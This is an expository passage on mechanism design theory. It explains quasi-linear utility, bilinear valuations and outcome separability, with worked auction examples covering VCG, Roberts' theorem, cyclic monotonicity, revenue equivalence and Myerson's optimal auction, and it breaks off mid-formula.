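# Structural assumptions in mechanism design: quasi-linear utility, bilinear valuations and outcome separability

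## What is a mechanism design problem, and what do the three assumptions say?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory and computer science that studies how to set rules for people who hold private information, as in auctions, votes, tax schedules and school admissions. Game theory usually takes the rules as given and predicts what the players will do. A mechanism designer starts from a goal, such as high revenue, and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates the problem in this form to papers the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1972 and 1973.

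Many methods for finding good mechanisms, on paper or by computer, depend on three assumptions about preferences and outcomes: quasi-linear utility, bilinear valuations and outcome separability. A small example can illustrate all three.

### A seller, two buyers and two photographs

A seller offers two photographs, A and B, to two buyers. Each buyer knows what the photographs are worth to them, but the seller does not. This private information is the buyer's type. Buyer i's type is a pair of dollar values, t_i = (t_iA, t_iB), each between 0 and 10. Suppose buyer 1 has type (6, 3) and buyer 2 has type (4, 5).

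Buyer i receives a local outcome x_i = (x_iA, x_iB), where x_iA and x_iB are the probabilities of getting photographs A and B. For example, (1, 0) means that the buyer gets A for certain, and (½, 0) means that the buyer gets A with probability ½ and never gets B. The two local outcomes form the global outcome x = (x_1, x_2). X_i denotes the set of local outcomes available to buyer i, and X the set of global outcomes that the seller can carry out. Buyer i also makes a payment p_i and has utility u_i(x_i, p_i; t_i). A buyer who stays out receives nothing, pays nothing and has utility 0.

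The designer, here the seller, also has an objective, written u_0(x, p; t). For a seller who wants revenue, it is p_1 + p_2. A seller with production costs would subtract them from revenue, and a public body might use the sum of the buyers' values instead.

In a direct mechanism, the designer asks all agents to report their types and then applies two rules that everyone knows in advance. The allocation rule x(·) maps the reports to a global outcome, and the payment rule p(·) maps them to payments. For example, the designer could run a second-price auction for each photograph, in which the buyer with the higher report wins and pays the other buyer's report. If both buyers report the types above honestly, buyer 1 gets A for 4 dollars, buyer 2 gets B for 3 dollars, and the seller earns 7 dollars.

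The designer does not know the types but does know their joint probability distribution F, and therefore looks for the rules that maximize

E[u_0(x(t), p(t); t)], with t drawn from F,

among all rules that give the agents good reason to take part and to report honestly. The problem is harder than it looks. Curry, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Mechanism Design*, a survey of computational methods, wrote that almost nothing analytical was known about revenue-maximizing truthful auctions with several bidders and several goods, even for bidders who simply add up their values. The exceptions they named were Roger Myerson's 1981 solution for a single good and a 2017 result for values that can take only two levels.

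### Honest reports and willing participants

Let u_i(r_i, r_−i | t_i) stand for the utility of agent i, whose real type is t_i, when agent i reports r_i and the others report r_−i. A mechanism is truthful if

u_i(t_i, r_−i | t_i) ≥ u_i(r_i, r_−i | t_i)

for every agent i, every real type t_i, every other report r_i and every combination r_−i of reports by the others. Economists call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. The second-price auction satisfies it. An auction in which winners pay their own bids does not: buyer 1 gains nothing by reporting 6 for photograph A and paying 6, and gains 1.50 by reporting 4.50.

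A weaker requirement, Bayesian incentive compatibility, asks only that honesty be best on average, when the others report honestly:

E[u_i(t_i, t_−i | t_i)] ≥ E[u_i(r_i, t_−i | t_i)],

where the average runs over the others' types, given agent i's own. The difference matters in practice. Suppose that the two buyers' values for A are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and that the seller gives A to the higher report for half of that report. A buyer with value t who reports r wins with probability r/10 and so expects (t − r/2) · r/10, which is largest at r = t. Honesty is therefore best on average. Yet if buyer 1 learned that buyer 2 had reported 4, buyer 1 would rather report slightly more than 4 and pay about 2 than report 6 and pay 3. The Bayesian form thus relies on agents who share the designer's beliefs and know nothing more about each other, and the dominant-strategy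 form does without beliefs altogether.

Individual rationality is the condition that keeps people in the room. No truthful agent may end up worse off than by staying out:

u_i(t_i, r_−i | t_i) ≥ 0 for every agent i, type t_i and reports r_−i.

Real auctions can have many rounds and complicated bids, but we can look only at direct mechanisms because of the revelation principle. It states that if the agents have dominant strategies in some mechanism, then there is also a truthful direct mechanism that gives the same outcome and the same payments for every combination of types. The designer obtains it by collecting the types and then playing each agent's original strategy on that agent's behalf. A Bayesian version also holds. Novikov cautions that the principle guarantees an equilibrium in which everyone is honest, but not that it is the only equilibrium.

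### The menu principle

The truthfulness condition compares every type with every possible lie, which gives little help in constructing a mechanism. An equivalent description is much more useful. In the second-price auctions, if buyer 2's report is held at (4, 5), any report by buyer 1 leads to one of four options, at a price determined by buyer 2's report.

| Item for buyer 1 | Price | Worth to type (6, 3) | Utility |
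|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| A and B | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Buyer 1's report determines which row applies but does not affect the prices. An honest report leads to the row with the highest utility, which is A for 4 dollars.

The menu principle says that all truthful mechanisms work like this. A mechanism is truthful exactly when, for every agent and every combination of reports by the others, two things hold:

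- each item that the agent can obtain has a price that does not depend on the agent's own report;
- the agent receives an item that is a favourite, at those prices, for the type reported.

Nisan proves it in a few lines in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. If the two conditions hold, an agent who lies can only get an item from the same menu at its listed price. Reporting honestly already gets the agent the best one, so lying never helps.

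Conversely, suppose the mechanism is truthful. Then each item has one price. If two reports led to the same item at different prices, an agent whose true type was the more expensive report would make the cheaper one instead, which contradicts truthfulness. Each type also receives its favourite item, because otherwise an agent of that type would misreport to get an item it liked better.

Some local outcomes may be unavailable to the agent whatever it reports. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) gives these an infinite price, which makes the menu a pricing rule, a function that assigns a price to every local outcome. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) ensures individual rationality by putting "nothing, for a price of zero" on every menu.

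The proof assumes only that agents care about nothing beyond their own item and payment, and that they prefer to pay less. It needs none of the three assumptions, and it also works without money. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) applies the same idea to assigning applicants to institutions. For example, if applicants choose one after another in a fixed order, each applicant's menu is the list of places still free, and nobody can lengthen their own list by misreporting.

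*Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces the idea to work by Peter Hammond in 1979, and its common name, the taxation principle, to Roger Guesnerie in 1981. Vladimir Burkov and Enaleev published an equivalent theorem in 1985 in the Soviet theory of active systems. That theory and mechanism design developed in different scientific communities, which, as Novikov notes, did not cite each other early on.

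A designer can therefore search over menus instead of all allocation and payment rules. The principle leaves open how to find the best menus and whether the items that different agents pick can be delivered together. The three assumptions address these questions.

### The three assumptions in symbols

Quasi-linear utility means that utility equals valuation minus payment:

u_i = v_i(x_i, t_i) − p_i.

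The valuation v_i(x_i, t_i) is what the local outcome is worth to the agent before payment. Buyer 1, who values A at 6 and pays 4, has a utility of 2. Each additional dollar of payment lowers utility by one unit, regardless of how much the buyer has already spent or what the buyer receives. A buyer with a firm budget of 3 dollars does not fit the formula.

A bilinear valuation has the form

v_i(x_i, t_i) = x_i·t_i + c_i(x_i),

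where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For buyer 1, A alone is worth 1·6 + 0·3 = 6, both photographs are worth 9, and a coin toss for A is worth 3. The last figure shows that the buyer has to be neutral towards risk. The term c_i(x_i) can be any function of the outcome that the designer knows and that does not depend on the type, with c_i = 0 for receiving nothing. If everyone knew that the two photographs gain 2 dollars in value as a pair, c_i would equal 2 for the pair, and buyer 1 would value it at 11. In terms of calculus, the mixed second derivative of v_i in outcome and type is constant.

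Outcome separability concerns what the seller can deliver:

X = X_1 × ... × X_n.

Outcome separability requires any local outcome for one agent to be compatible with any local outcome for every other. Leaving lotteries aside, each of the two buyers can receive nothing, A, B or both, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. If the photographs are digital files, the seller can deliver all 16. If they are signed originals, each goes to buyer 1, buyer 2 or nobody, so only 3 × 3 = 9 are possible.

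The gap appears when the seller posts one price per item, say 3 dollars for A and 4 dollars for B. Buyer 1 then wants A and buyer 2 wants both. The seller can serve both buyers if the items are files, but not if they are originals, because both buyers have chosen A, even though each menu is truthful on its own. The second-price auctions avoid this conflict because the price each buyer faces depends on the other's bid. A costs buyer 1 four dollars and buyer 2 six, so only buyer 1 wants it.

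*Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups these three conditions as the "algorithmic boundary" of its method, which trains a neural network to set menu prices. The conditions themselves are much older. William Vickrey's 1961 auction already assumes that a bidder's utility is value minus price. Jean-Charles Rochet showed in 1987 that truthful mechanisms give agents a utility that is convex in their type, a result that relies on valuations being linear in the type. Earlier work on auctions of digital goods also assumed that the seller could serve every buyer at once.

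### Restrictions that matter and restrictions that only tidy up

Some assumptions only simplify the notation. Suppose a buyer's taste is a single number s, and she values A at 2s and B at s. The type then has one entry and the outcome has two, so the product x·t is undefined. The designer can relabel the type as (2s, s), and every truthful mechanism carries over with the same payments. Ma and colleagues prove this for any valuation in which a fixed, known matrix links outcomes and types. They also drop any part of the valuation that depends on the type alone. For example, if buyer 1 already owns pictures worth some private amount, she keeps that amount whatever happens in the sale, so leaving it out changes no decision.

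Other assumptions exclude some problems. For example, a buyer with a 3-dollar budget does not have quasi-linear utility, however one relabels the problem. The test is whether the designer can translate an excluded problem into an admitted one with the same truthful mechanisms and the same value for the designer. Sometimes the answer depends on how one describes the outcome. A private bonus for owning both photographs does not fit the bilinear formula when the outcome has only one entry for each photograph, but it fits when the pair has its own entry.

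Outcome separability is the least clear case. The 2025 text describes a translation in which the designer allows every combination and incurs a heavy penalty for the impossible ones. This theoretical equivalence does not automatically give a usable procedure. The conference version of *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that its method cannot directly learn feasible auctions with one unit of each good.

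### The assumptions that usually go unmentioned

The three assumptions tend to come with several others, one of which is that the designer knows the distribution F. The objective and the Bayesian condition depend on F, but dominant-strategy truthfulness and individual rationality do not. Designers who have only records of past bidders must estimate F. Novikov explains that the theory of active systems traditionally does without F. It starts from a set of possible types without probabilities and judges a mechanism by its worst case.

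Agents have private values, meaning that an agent's utility depends on that agent's own information and not on what others know. This is plausible for a photograph bought to hang on a wall. It is less plausible for a signed print bought to resell, if buyer 2 is a dealer who has reason to think the signature is forged. Buyer 1 would want to revise the value of 6 on hearing buyer 2's report, but v_i(x_i, t_i) doesn't allow this because it doesn't depend on buyer 2's information.

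The designer is risk-neutral and maximizes an expected value. A risk-neutral seller is indifferent between a certain 7 dollars and an even chance of 0 or 14 dollars, but someone selling a single valuable object once may not be.

Finally, the sets of types and local outcomes are convex and compact. Convex means any mixture of two members also belongs to the set. Compact means the set is bounded and includes its edges, so an agent facing continuous prices always has a favourite item. Ma and colleagues call the convexity assumptions "only technical". For outcomes, that is true only if the seller is willing to use lotteries, because the only mixture of "A for certain" and "nothing" is a chance of A. Curry and colleagues report that, with finitely many types, finding an optimal mechanism with lotteries is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem for which good software exists.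 Without lotteries, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

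## Why is utility usually assumed to be quasi-linear?

The formula u_i = v_i(x_i, t_i) − p_i combines four assumptions about how people treat money. A person can satisfy some and not others, and most of the classical results of mechanism design rely on more than one.

### Four claims about money

One part of the quasi-linearity assumption is that there are no income effects, meaning that what an agent would pay for an outcome does not depend on the agent's wealth. The textbook chapter *Protocols for Strategic Agents* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) gives the example of a yacht, which a quasi-linear agent cannot value more when rich than when poor.

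The formula also makes agents risk-neutral about payments. Shoham and Leyton-Brown illustrate this with a lottery ticket that costs x dollars and pays 2x dollars half the time. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between buying the ticket and not buying it, whatever the price, but most people would buy it for 1 dollar and refuse it for 10,000.

Risk neutrality does not follow from the absence of income effects. Suppose a buyer would pay at most 6 dollars for A, however rich she is, but is risk-averse. In a truthful mechanism without lotteries, she behaves like a quasi-linear buyer because she ranks the items on a menu in the same order. Her risk aversion matters when the mechanism uses lotteries or when truthful reporting is best only on average.

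Nobody runs out of money, either. The designer can charge or reward an agent any amount, and the agent can always pay.

Finally, money provides a common unit. Utility has no natural unit, so one agent's utility could fall by 1 for each dollar paid and another's by 3. Shoham and Leyton-Brown call utility transferable when this rate is the same for every agent. One agent can then transfer utility to another by paying them, and buyer 1's value of 6 can be added to buyer 2's value of 4. The total measures willingness to pay rather than happiness, since a dollar may matter more to the poorer buyer.

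### With transfers, efficiency means the largest sum

Suppose two agents share an office and must choose one of three pictures, A, B or C, for the wall. Agent 1 values them at $6, $3 and $0 respectively, and agent 2 values them at $0, $4 and $5.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. All three pictures are Pareto efficient if the two agents cannot exchange money, because every change of picture hurts one agent, but only B is efficient if they can. Suppose A is on the wall and nobody has paid anything, so the utilities are 6 and 0. If they replace A with B and agent 2 pays $3.50 to agent 1, agent 1 has 3 + 3.50 = 6.50 and agent 2 has 4 − 3.50 = 0.50, so both gain.

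The same argument works in general. Let W(x) be the sum of all agents' values for outcome x, and suppose another outcome x′ has a sum larger by d. The designer can switch to x′ and adjust the payments so that each of the n agents gains d/n without changing the total paid, so x was not efficient. Conversely, for any fixed total of payments, the agents' utilities add up to W(x) minus that total. If W(x) is already as large as possible, one agent can gain only if another loses. Shoham and Grenager (2002) point out in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Systems* that payments among the agents do not change the sum of their utilities.

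An outcome is Pareto efficient exactly when it maximizes the sum of values. The designer can choose the outcome first and decide afterwards who pays whom. This holds only if the agents can pay. If agent 2 had only 2 dollars, agent 2 could not compensate agent 1 for losing A, so A would be Pareto efficient.

### Without money, only dictatorships are truthful

The sum of values is useful only if the designer can learn the values, and without payments people often have a reason to misreport them. Shoham and Grenager describe four children who vote on which sport to play. Will and Liam like volleyball best, Vic likes soccer best, and Ray likes basketball best and volleyball least. The sport with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties. If all four vote honestly, volleyball wins with two votes. Ray therefore votes for soccer, which creates a tie and gives him an even chance of avoiding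 volleyball.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that no clever voting rule can avoid this problem. Consider any rule without lotteries that picks an outcome from the agents' rankings. Suppose that

- there are at least three outcomes,
- the rule can select each of them for some combination of rankings,
- agents may have any ranking whatsoever, and
- honesty is a dominant strategy.

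Then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed agent always gets their favourite outcome.

*Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* derives the theorem from Kenneth Arrow's earlier result about collective rankings. The proof uses a truthful rule to construct a ranking for the whole group. The group ranks A above B if the rule picks A when A and B are moved to the top of everybody's list. Because the rule is truthful, these pairwise decisions form a consistent ranking. If the rule were not a dictatorship, the group's ranking would follow unanimous opinion, order A and B based only on how people rank A and B, and have no dictator. Arrow proved that these conditions are incompatible, so the rule must be a dictatorship.

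The theorem fails if any of its conditions is dropped. With only two outcomes, majority voting is truthful. A rule that ignores C and takes a majority vote between A and B is also truthful, but it can never select C. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that the theorem does not hold for concepts weaker than dominant strategies, such as Bayesian incentive compatibility.

Payments make it possible to avoid this problem because they restrict preferences. An outcome now consists of a picture and a list of payments, and agents can no longer rank these combinations in any order they like. Everyone prefers to pay less, and an agent who would pay 3 dollars to have A instead of B would do so regardless of how much they already pay. Agents can also use payments to express how strongly they prefer one picture to another, which they cannot do by only ranking the pictures.

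### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is truthful and always selects the outcome with the largest sum of values. It takes its name from William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed it between 1961 and 1973. The designer picks the outcome a with the highest sum of reported values and charges each agent for the loss that this agent's presence causes the others:

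p_i = max_b Σ_{j≠i} v_j(b) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a).

The first term is the best total the others could get without agent i, and the second is the total they get from the chosen outcome.

In the office example, the agents' values sum to 6 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, so the designer chooses B. Without agent 1, the designer would choose C, which is worth 5 to agent 2, while B is worth 4. Agent 1 therefore pays the difference, 1 dollar. Without agent 2, the designer would choose A, which is worth 6 to agent 1, while B is worth 3, so agent 2 pays 3 dollars. Agent 1's utility is 3 − 1 = 2, and agent 2's is 4 − 3 = 1.

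Applying the payment formula to each picture gives the menus that the two agents face.

| Picture | Price for agent 1 | Utility of agent 1 | Price for agent 2 | Utility of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 6 | −1 |

Both agents prefer B at these prices, and neither can change their own prices. If agent 1 overstated their value for A as 8, the designer would choose A, but agent 1 would pay 5 dollars and have a utility of 1 instead of 2. If agent 2 reported 8 for C, the designer would choose C, and agent 2 would pay 6 dollars for an outcome worth 5 to them.

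The general proof is short. Agent i's utility is

v_i(a) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a) − max_b Σ_{j≠i} v_j(b).

Agent i's report does not affect the last term. The other two terms add up to the sum of everyone's values, including agent i's true valuation. If agent i reports honestly, the designer maximizes exactly this sum, so lying cannot increase it. The argument depends on quasi-linearity because we get the agent's utility by adding a payment in dollars to a value in dollars. If the agent felt a payment of 3 dollars as a loss of 5, the sum would no longer match what the agent wants.

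When no agent has a negative value for any outcome, the VCG mechanism is also individually rational and never pays money to an agent. With a single item for sale, it is the second-price auction.

### Roberts' theorem

A designer may want something other than the largest sum of values. The VCG mechanism allows some adjustment. The designer can give each agent i a positive weight w_i, add a constant c_a to each outcome a, and rule some outcomes out from the start. The designer then chooses the remaining outcome that maximizes

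c_a + Σ_i w_i·v_i(a).

Such a mechanism is an affine maximizer, and suitably adjusted payments keep it truthful. For example, if the designer adds a constant of 3 to picture C, the totals become 6, 7 and 8, and C wins. Agent 1 pays nothing. Agent 2 pays 3 dollars, because without agent 2 the best total would be 6 and C's total would be 3, all of it from the constant.

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that every truthful mechanism is an affine maximizer if there are at least three outcomes, the mechanism can select each of them, and every agent could have any values for them. *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem* (Dobzinski and Nisan) describes the original proof as "somewhat 'magical'" and replaces it with one built from separate parts. *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem* (Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan) gives two more.

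The theorem has the same form as Gibbard–Satterthwaite but allows a much larger family of mechanisms. It rarely applies to auctions because, as Curry and colleagues explain, it would require bidders who could value an item at any positive or negative number and might care just as strongly about the items their opponents receive. In an ordinary sale, buyer 1 is indifferent between buyer 2 getting photograph B and nobody getting it. This restriction allows truthful mechanisms that are not affine maximizers. For example, if each agent's type is a single number, the value of winning, a rule that maximizes the sum of the squared values can be truthful.

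A designer who searches only among affine maximizers may therefore miss the best auction. Dobzinski and Nisan hoped that their proof would help extend the theorem to restricted settings such as auctions of several items. According to the lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments*, good general conditions are known only at two extremes, when preferences are unrestricted and when they depend on essentially one number.

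### How payments drop out of the truthfulness condition

Another approach is to start with a rule that assigns an outcome to each type and check whether any payments make it truthful. Suppose the other agents' reports are fixed and a single agent has one of three types, K, L or M, with the following values for pictures A, B and C.

| Type | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 2 | 3 |
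| M | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The designer wants to give A to type K, B to type L and C to type M. Type K must not gain by claiming to be type L, so 2 − p_A ≥ 3 − p_B, which means B must cost at least 1 dollar more than A. By the same reasoning for types L and M, C must cost at least 1 dollar more than B, and A must cost at least 1 dollar more than C. No prices can meet all three requirements, because adding the inequalities cancels the prices and leaves 0 ≥ 3.

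This cancellation works for any number of types. Let x(s) be the outcome for type s, and let s_0, s_1, ..., s_k be any list of types, with s_{k+1} = s_0 so that the list forms a cycle. Adding the truthfulness conditions around the cycle gives

Σ_j [v(x(s_j), s_{j+1}) − v(x(s_j), s_j)] ≤ 0, where j runs from 0 to k.

In words, if every type in a cycle passes its outcome to the next type, the total value must not rise. In the example it rises from 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 to 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. This condition is called cyclic monotonicity. Jean-Charles Rochet proved in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) that it is also sufficient, meaning that if it holds for every cycle, some payments make the rule truthful.

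One way to find the prices is to set one outcome's price to zero and follow chains of types away from it. Each step in a chain sets a minimum price difference, as in the example, and the price of an outcome is the largest total along any chain that leads to it. Under cyclic monotonicity, going around a circle never adds to the total, so the largest total is finite. Suppose type M's value for A falls from 3 to 0. Passing the pictures around the circle then gives a total value of 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, which is no higher than before. The procedure gives prices of 0, 1 and 2 dollars for A, B and C, and no type gains by lying at these prices.

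The original example shows why comparing two types at a time is not enough. If K and L swap pictures, their total value falls from 4 to 3, and the other two pairs behave in the same way. The violation appears only when all three types exchange pictures in a circle. The condition that no two types can raise their total value by swapping is called weak monotonicity. It is sufficient when a type is a single number and higher types always gain more from a larger outcome, in which case it means that higher types get more. It is also sufficient when there are finitely many outcomes and the set of possible valuations is convex, but the three isolated types in the example do not form a convex set.

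Rochet (2024) recalls in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* that his 1987 note extended Tyrrell Rockafellar's result that the same condition identifies the slopes of convex functions. This is why convexity becomes important when values are linear in the type. Rochet's version allows any form of valuation but requires quasi-linearity, because a price cancels only if it lowers every type's utility by the same amount. Tian and Hu (2024) give a more complicated cyclic condition that works without quasi-linearity in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*.

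### Revenue equivalence

When types vary continuously, the truthfulness conditions show that suitable payments exist and almost completely determine them. Myerson used this fact in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) to find the single-item auction with the highest expected revenue.

Consider a buyer whose value t for the item lies between 0 and some maximum, and suppose that the other buyers report honestly. Let Q(t) be the buyer's probability of winning after reporting t, let P(t) be the expected payment, and let

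U(t) = t·Q(t) − P(t)

be the buyer's expected utility from an honest report. A buyer with value t who reports s instead expects t·Q(s) − P(s), which equals U(s) + (t − s)·Q(s). Honesty therefore requires

U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)·Q(s).

The same condition holds with s and t exchanged. Together, the two give

(t − s)·Q(s) ≤ U(t) − U(s) ≤ (t − s)·Q(t).

If t is larger than s, then Q(t) must be at least as large as Q(s), so a higher value never lowers the chance of winning. Dividing by t − s and letting s approach t shows that utility rises with the buyer's value at rate Q(t). Hence

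U(t) = U(0) + ∫_0^t Q(s) ds

and

P(t) = t·Q(t) − ∫_0^t Q(s) ds − U(0).

The right-hand side contains only the allocation rule and the utility of a buyer with value zero. Two auctions that award the item in the same way and give that buyer the same utility therefore produce the same expected revenue, even if their payment rules differ. This result is the revenue equivalence theorem.

For example, suppose two buyers have independent values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the item always goes to the buyer with the higher value. A buyer with value t wins with probability t, so the formula gives an expected payment of t²/2. The average of t² is 1/3, so each buyer pays 1/6 on average and the seller earns 1/3. The second-price auction has this expected revenue. So does the auction in which the winner pays half of the winning report, which is truthful only on average, and the auction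 in which both buyers pay half the square of their own report, win or lose. If the buyers were risk-averse, they would care how the payments were spread over winning and losing, and revenue equivalence would fail.

A similar result holds for dominant strategies. *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* shows that if the set of possible valuations is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces, the outcome rule fixes an agent's payments up to an amount that does not depend on the agent's own report. If values could only be whole dollars, the set would not be connected, and the designer could shift the prices by a few cents without giving anyone a reason to lie.

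This uniqueness means that an efficient mechanism can run a deficit. Suppose a seller values a photograph at 4 dollars and a buyer values it at 6, and the designer wants them to trade whenever the buyer's value is higher. If nobody pays when there is no trade, the only truthful payments have the buyer pay 4 dollars and the seller receive 6, so somebody else has to provide the missing 2 dollars. Public projects can also run a deficit. If a footbridge costs 10 dollars and two neighbours value it at 7 and 6, the VCG mechanism builds it and charges them 10 − 6 = 4 and 10 − 7 = 3, which leaves 3 dollars of the cost uncovered. No other truthful and individually rational mechanism that always makes the efficient choice can cover more of the cost.

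### Myerson's optimal auction

Since the allocation rule determines the payments, a seller who wants to maximize revenue only has to choose the allocation rule. Let F(t) be the probability that a buyer's value is at most t, with density f(t). The seller sets U(0) = 0, because giving the lowest type more would reduce revenue. The expected payment is then the average of t·Q(t) − ∫_0^t Q(s) ds over the buyer's possible values t.

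The second average is easier to calculate by looking at one value s at a time. Winning with probability Q(s) at value s raises the utility of every type above s, and the share of these types is 1 − F(s). The average is therefore ∫ Q(s)·(1 − F(s)) ds, and the buyer's expected payment becomes

E[P(t)] = E[φ(t)·Q(t)], where φ(t) = t − (1 − F(t))/f(t).

Economists call φ(t) the virtual value. It is the buyer's value minus what the seller must give up to keep buyers honest, since selling to a buyer with value t forces the seller to leave more utility to all buyers with higher values. Brown University's *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) states that expected revenue equals expected "virtual welfare", the sum of the winners' virtual values.

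If φ rises with t, which Myerson calls the regular case, the best rule is for the seller to give the item to the buyer with the highest virtual value, or keep it if no virtual value exceeds the seller's own value for the item. The winner pays the lowest report that would still have won. Myerson's search included mechanisms in which honesty is only best on average, but the optimal auction is truthful in dominant strategies.

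For two buyers with values uniform on [0, 1] and a seller who has no use for the item, F(t) = t and f(t) = 1, so

φ(t) = t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1.

The virtual value is positive when t exceeds 1/2. The optimal mechanism is therefore a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2, below which the seller refuses to sell. There are three cases:

- Both values exceed 1/2, with probability 1/4. The winner pays the lower one, which is 2/3 on average, and this contributes 1/4 · 2/3 = 1/6.
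- Exactly one value exceeds 1/2, with probability 1/2. The winner pays the reserve price, and this contributes 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4.
- Neither value exceeds 1/2, with probability 1/4. The seller keeps the item and earns nothing.

Expected revenue is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, compared with 1/3 without a reserve price. The seller gains 1/12 on average but leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time, even though both buyers would have paid something for it, so the revenue-maximizing outcome is not always Pareto efficient. With a single buyer, the auction reduces to a fixed price of 1/2. The reserve price is the same for any number of such buyers.

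If the buyers differ, the item may go to the one who values it less. When buyer i's value t_i is uniform between 0 and b_i, the virtual value is 2t_i − b_i. Suppose buyer 1's values range up to 1 and buyer 2's up to 2. Buyer 1 with a value of 0.8 has a virtual value of 0.6 and beats buyer 2 with a value of 1.2, whose virtual value is 0.4. Subtracting more from buyer 2's value discourages buyer 2 from pretending to have a low value. This auction is also an affine maximizer, with constants of −b_i/2, but for most other distributions the virtual value is nonlinear and the best auction for unequal buyers is not an affine maximizer.

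In the irregular case, φ decreases over some range of values, so awarding the item to the buyer with the highest virtual value would sometimes make a buyer less likely to win if their value were higher. Myerson's solution, now known as ironing, replaces φ with a constant average over the affected range. Buyers in that range then tie, and the seller picks among them at random.

### What else Myerson assumed

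This result depends on other conditions besides quasi-linear utility. Myerson considers a single object and a seller who has no private information about it. The seller and the buyers agree on the probability distribution of each buyer's value, and each distribution has a positive density on a bounded interval. Buyers may revise their valuations when they learn what others think of the object, but only by adding a separate amount for each of the other buyers. *Preliminary notes on auction design* cautions that the general common-value model does not have this additive form, so Myerson's model may be less general than it looks.

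Myerson also assumes that values are statistically independent, and gives an example of what happens otherwise. Two buyers each value an object at 10 or 100. Both values are low with probability 1/3, both are high with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. The seller then does best with a strange auction:

- If both report 100, one of them, picked at random, buys the object for 100.
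- If only one reports 100, that buyer pays 100 for the object and the other pays 30 for nothing.
- If both report 10, one of them, picked at random, receives 15, and the other receives the object and 5.

The seller earns 70 on average, which is the entire expected value of the object to the buyer who values it most. The auction works because every report of 10 comes with a bet on the other buyer's report. A buyer who reports 10 loses 30 if the other reports 100 and gains 15 if the other reports 10. If the buyer's value is 10, the other's value is also 10 with probability 2/3, so the bet is worth 2/3 · 15 − 1/3 · 30 = 0. If the buyer's value is actually 100, the probabilities are reversed and the bet is worth −15, which exactly offsets the expected gain from sometimes getting the object at a low price.

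The example applies the quasi-linear formula to an extreme case. A buyer who values the object at 10 must be able and willing to pay 30 for nothing, and must be indifferent to risk. Myerson acknowledges that the analysis relies heavily on risk neutrality and that the best auctions for risk-averse buyers might be less extreme. The auction also has a second equilibrium in which both buyers always report 10, although changing the payments can remove it. If the seller is never allowed to pay the buyers, the highest possible revenue falls from 70 to 66⅔.

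The auction is more robust in the independent case without these changes of valuation. A seller who assumes the wrong distribution loses revenue but gives no buyer a reason to lie or stay away.

### The case for the convention, and doubts about it

Quasi-linear utility is easiest to defend when the stakes are small. Someone who buys a photograph for 4 dollars is hardly poorer afterwards, so the next dollar matters about as much as the last. Shoham and Leyton-Brown consider risk neutrality reasonable for moderate amounts of money. They acknowledge that the assumption is also made for mathematical reasons, and add that any alternative would require choosing a particular shape for people's attitude to money, which is often difficult to justify. Sákovics (2012), in *Revealed cardinal preference*, offers some support from consumer theory. If the marginal utility of money may vary between purchases,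 a quasi-linear model can explain the same purchases as the standard model of a consumer with a budget. Sákovics argues that this marginal utility is approximately constant in the short run.

Many bidders in large auctions are firms, and a firm that maximizes expected profit has quasi-linear utility by definition. Its payoff from winning a licence is the profit the licence will bring minus the price. It may also be able to spread the risk over many projects or shareholders. This defence is weaker for a firm that has to borrow to pay its bid, or whose managers would lose their jobs after a bad purchase.

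Economists probably assume quasi-linear utility more for tractability than for realism. Under this assumption, paying a dollar lowers every type's utility by the same amount. As a result, prices cancel when incentive constraints are summed around a cycle of types, a payment can align an agent's interest with the total value to all agents, and expected revenue can be written as an average of virtual values.

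Economists and computer scientists who use the assumption acknowledge its limits. *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* calls money with these properties an assumption, though "a fairly reasonable one in many circumstances". Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, call quasi-linearity strong and list settings that violate it, including budget limits, shortage of cash, wealth effects and risk aversion. They also list delayed payments, which impatient people discount, and systems that allocate goods for points that cannot be exchanged for money. The small-stakes defence is also least convincing for the sales in which a carefully designed auction can earn the most, because a licence or a company may cost a bidder a large share of its wealth.

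## What does quasi-linear utility rule out, and what survives without it?

Quasi-linear utility rules out buyers who cannot pay as much as an item is worth to them, who dislike risk, whose valuations depend on their wealth, or who pursue something other than value minus price. Some of these exclusions matter more than others, and in the mildest case the designer only has to change units.

### Agents for whom a dollar matters more

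Suppose an agent's utility is

u_i = v_i(x_i, t_i) − α_i·p_i,

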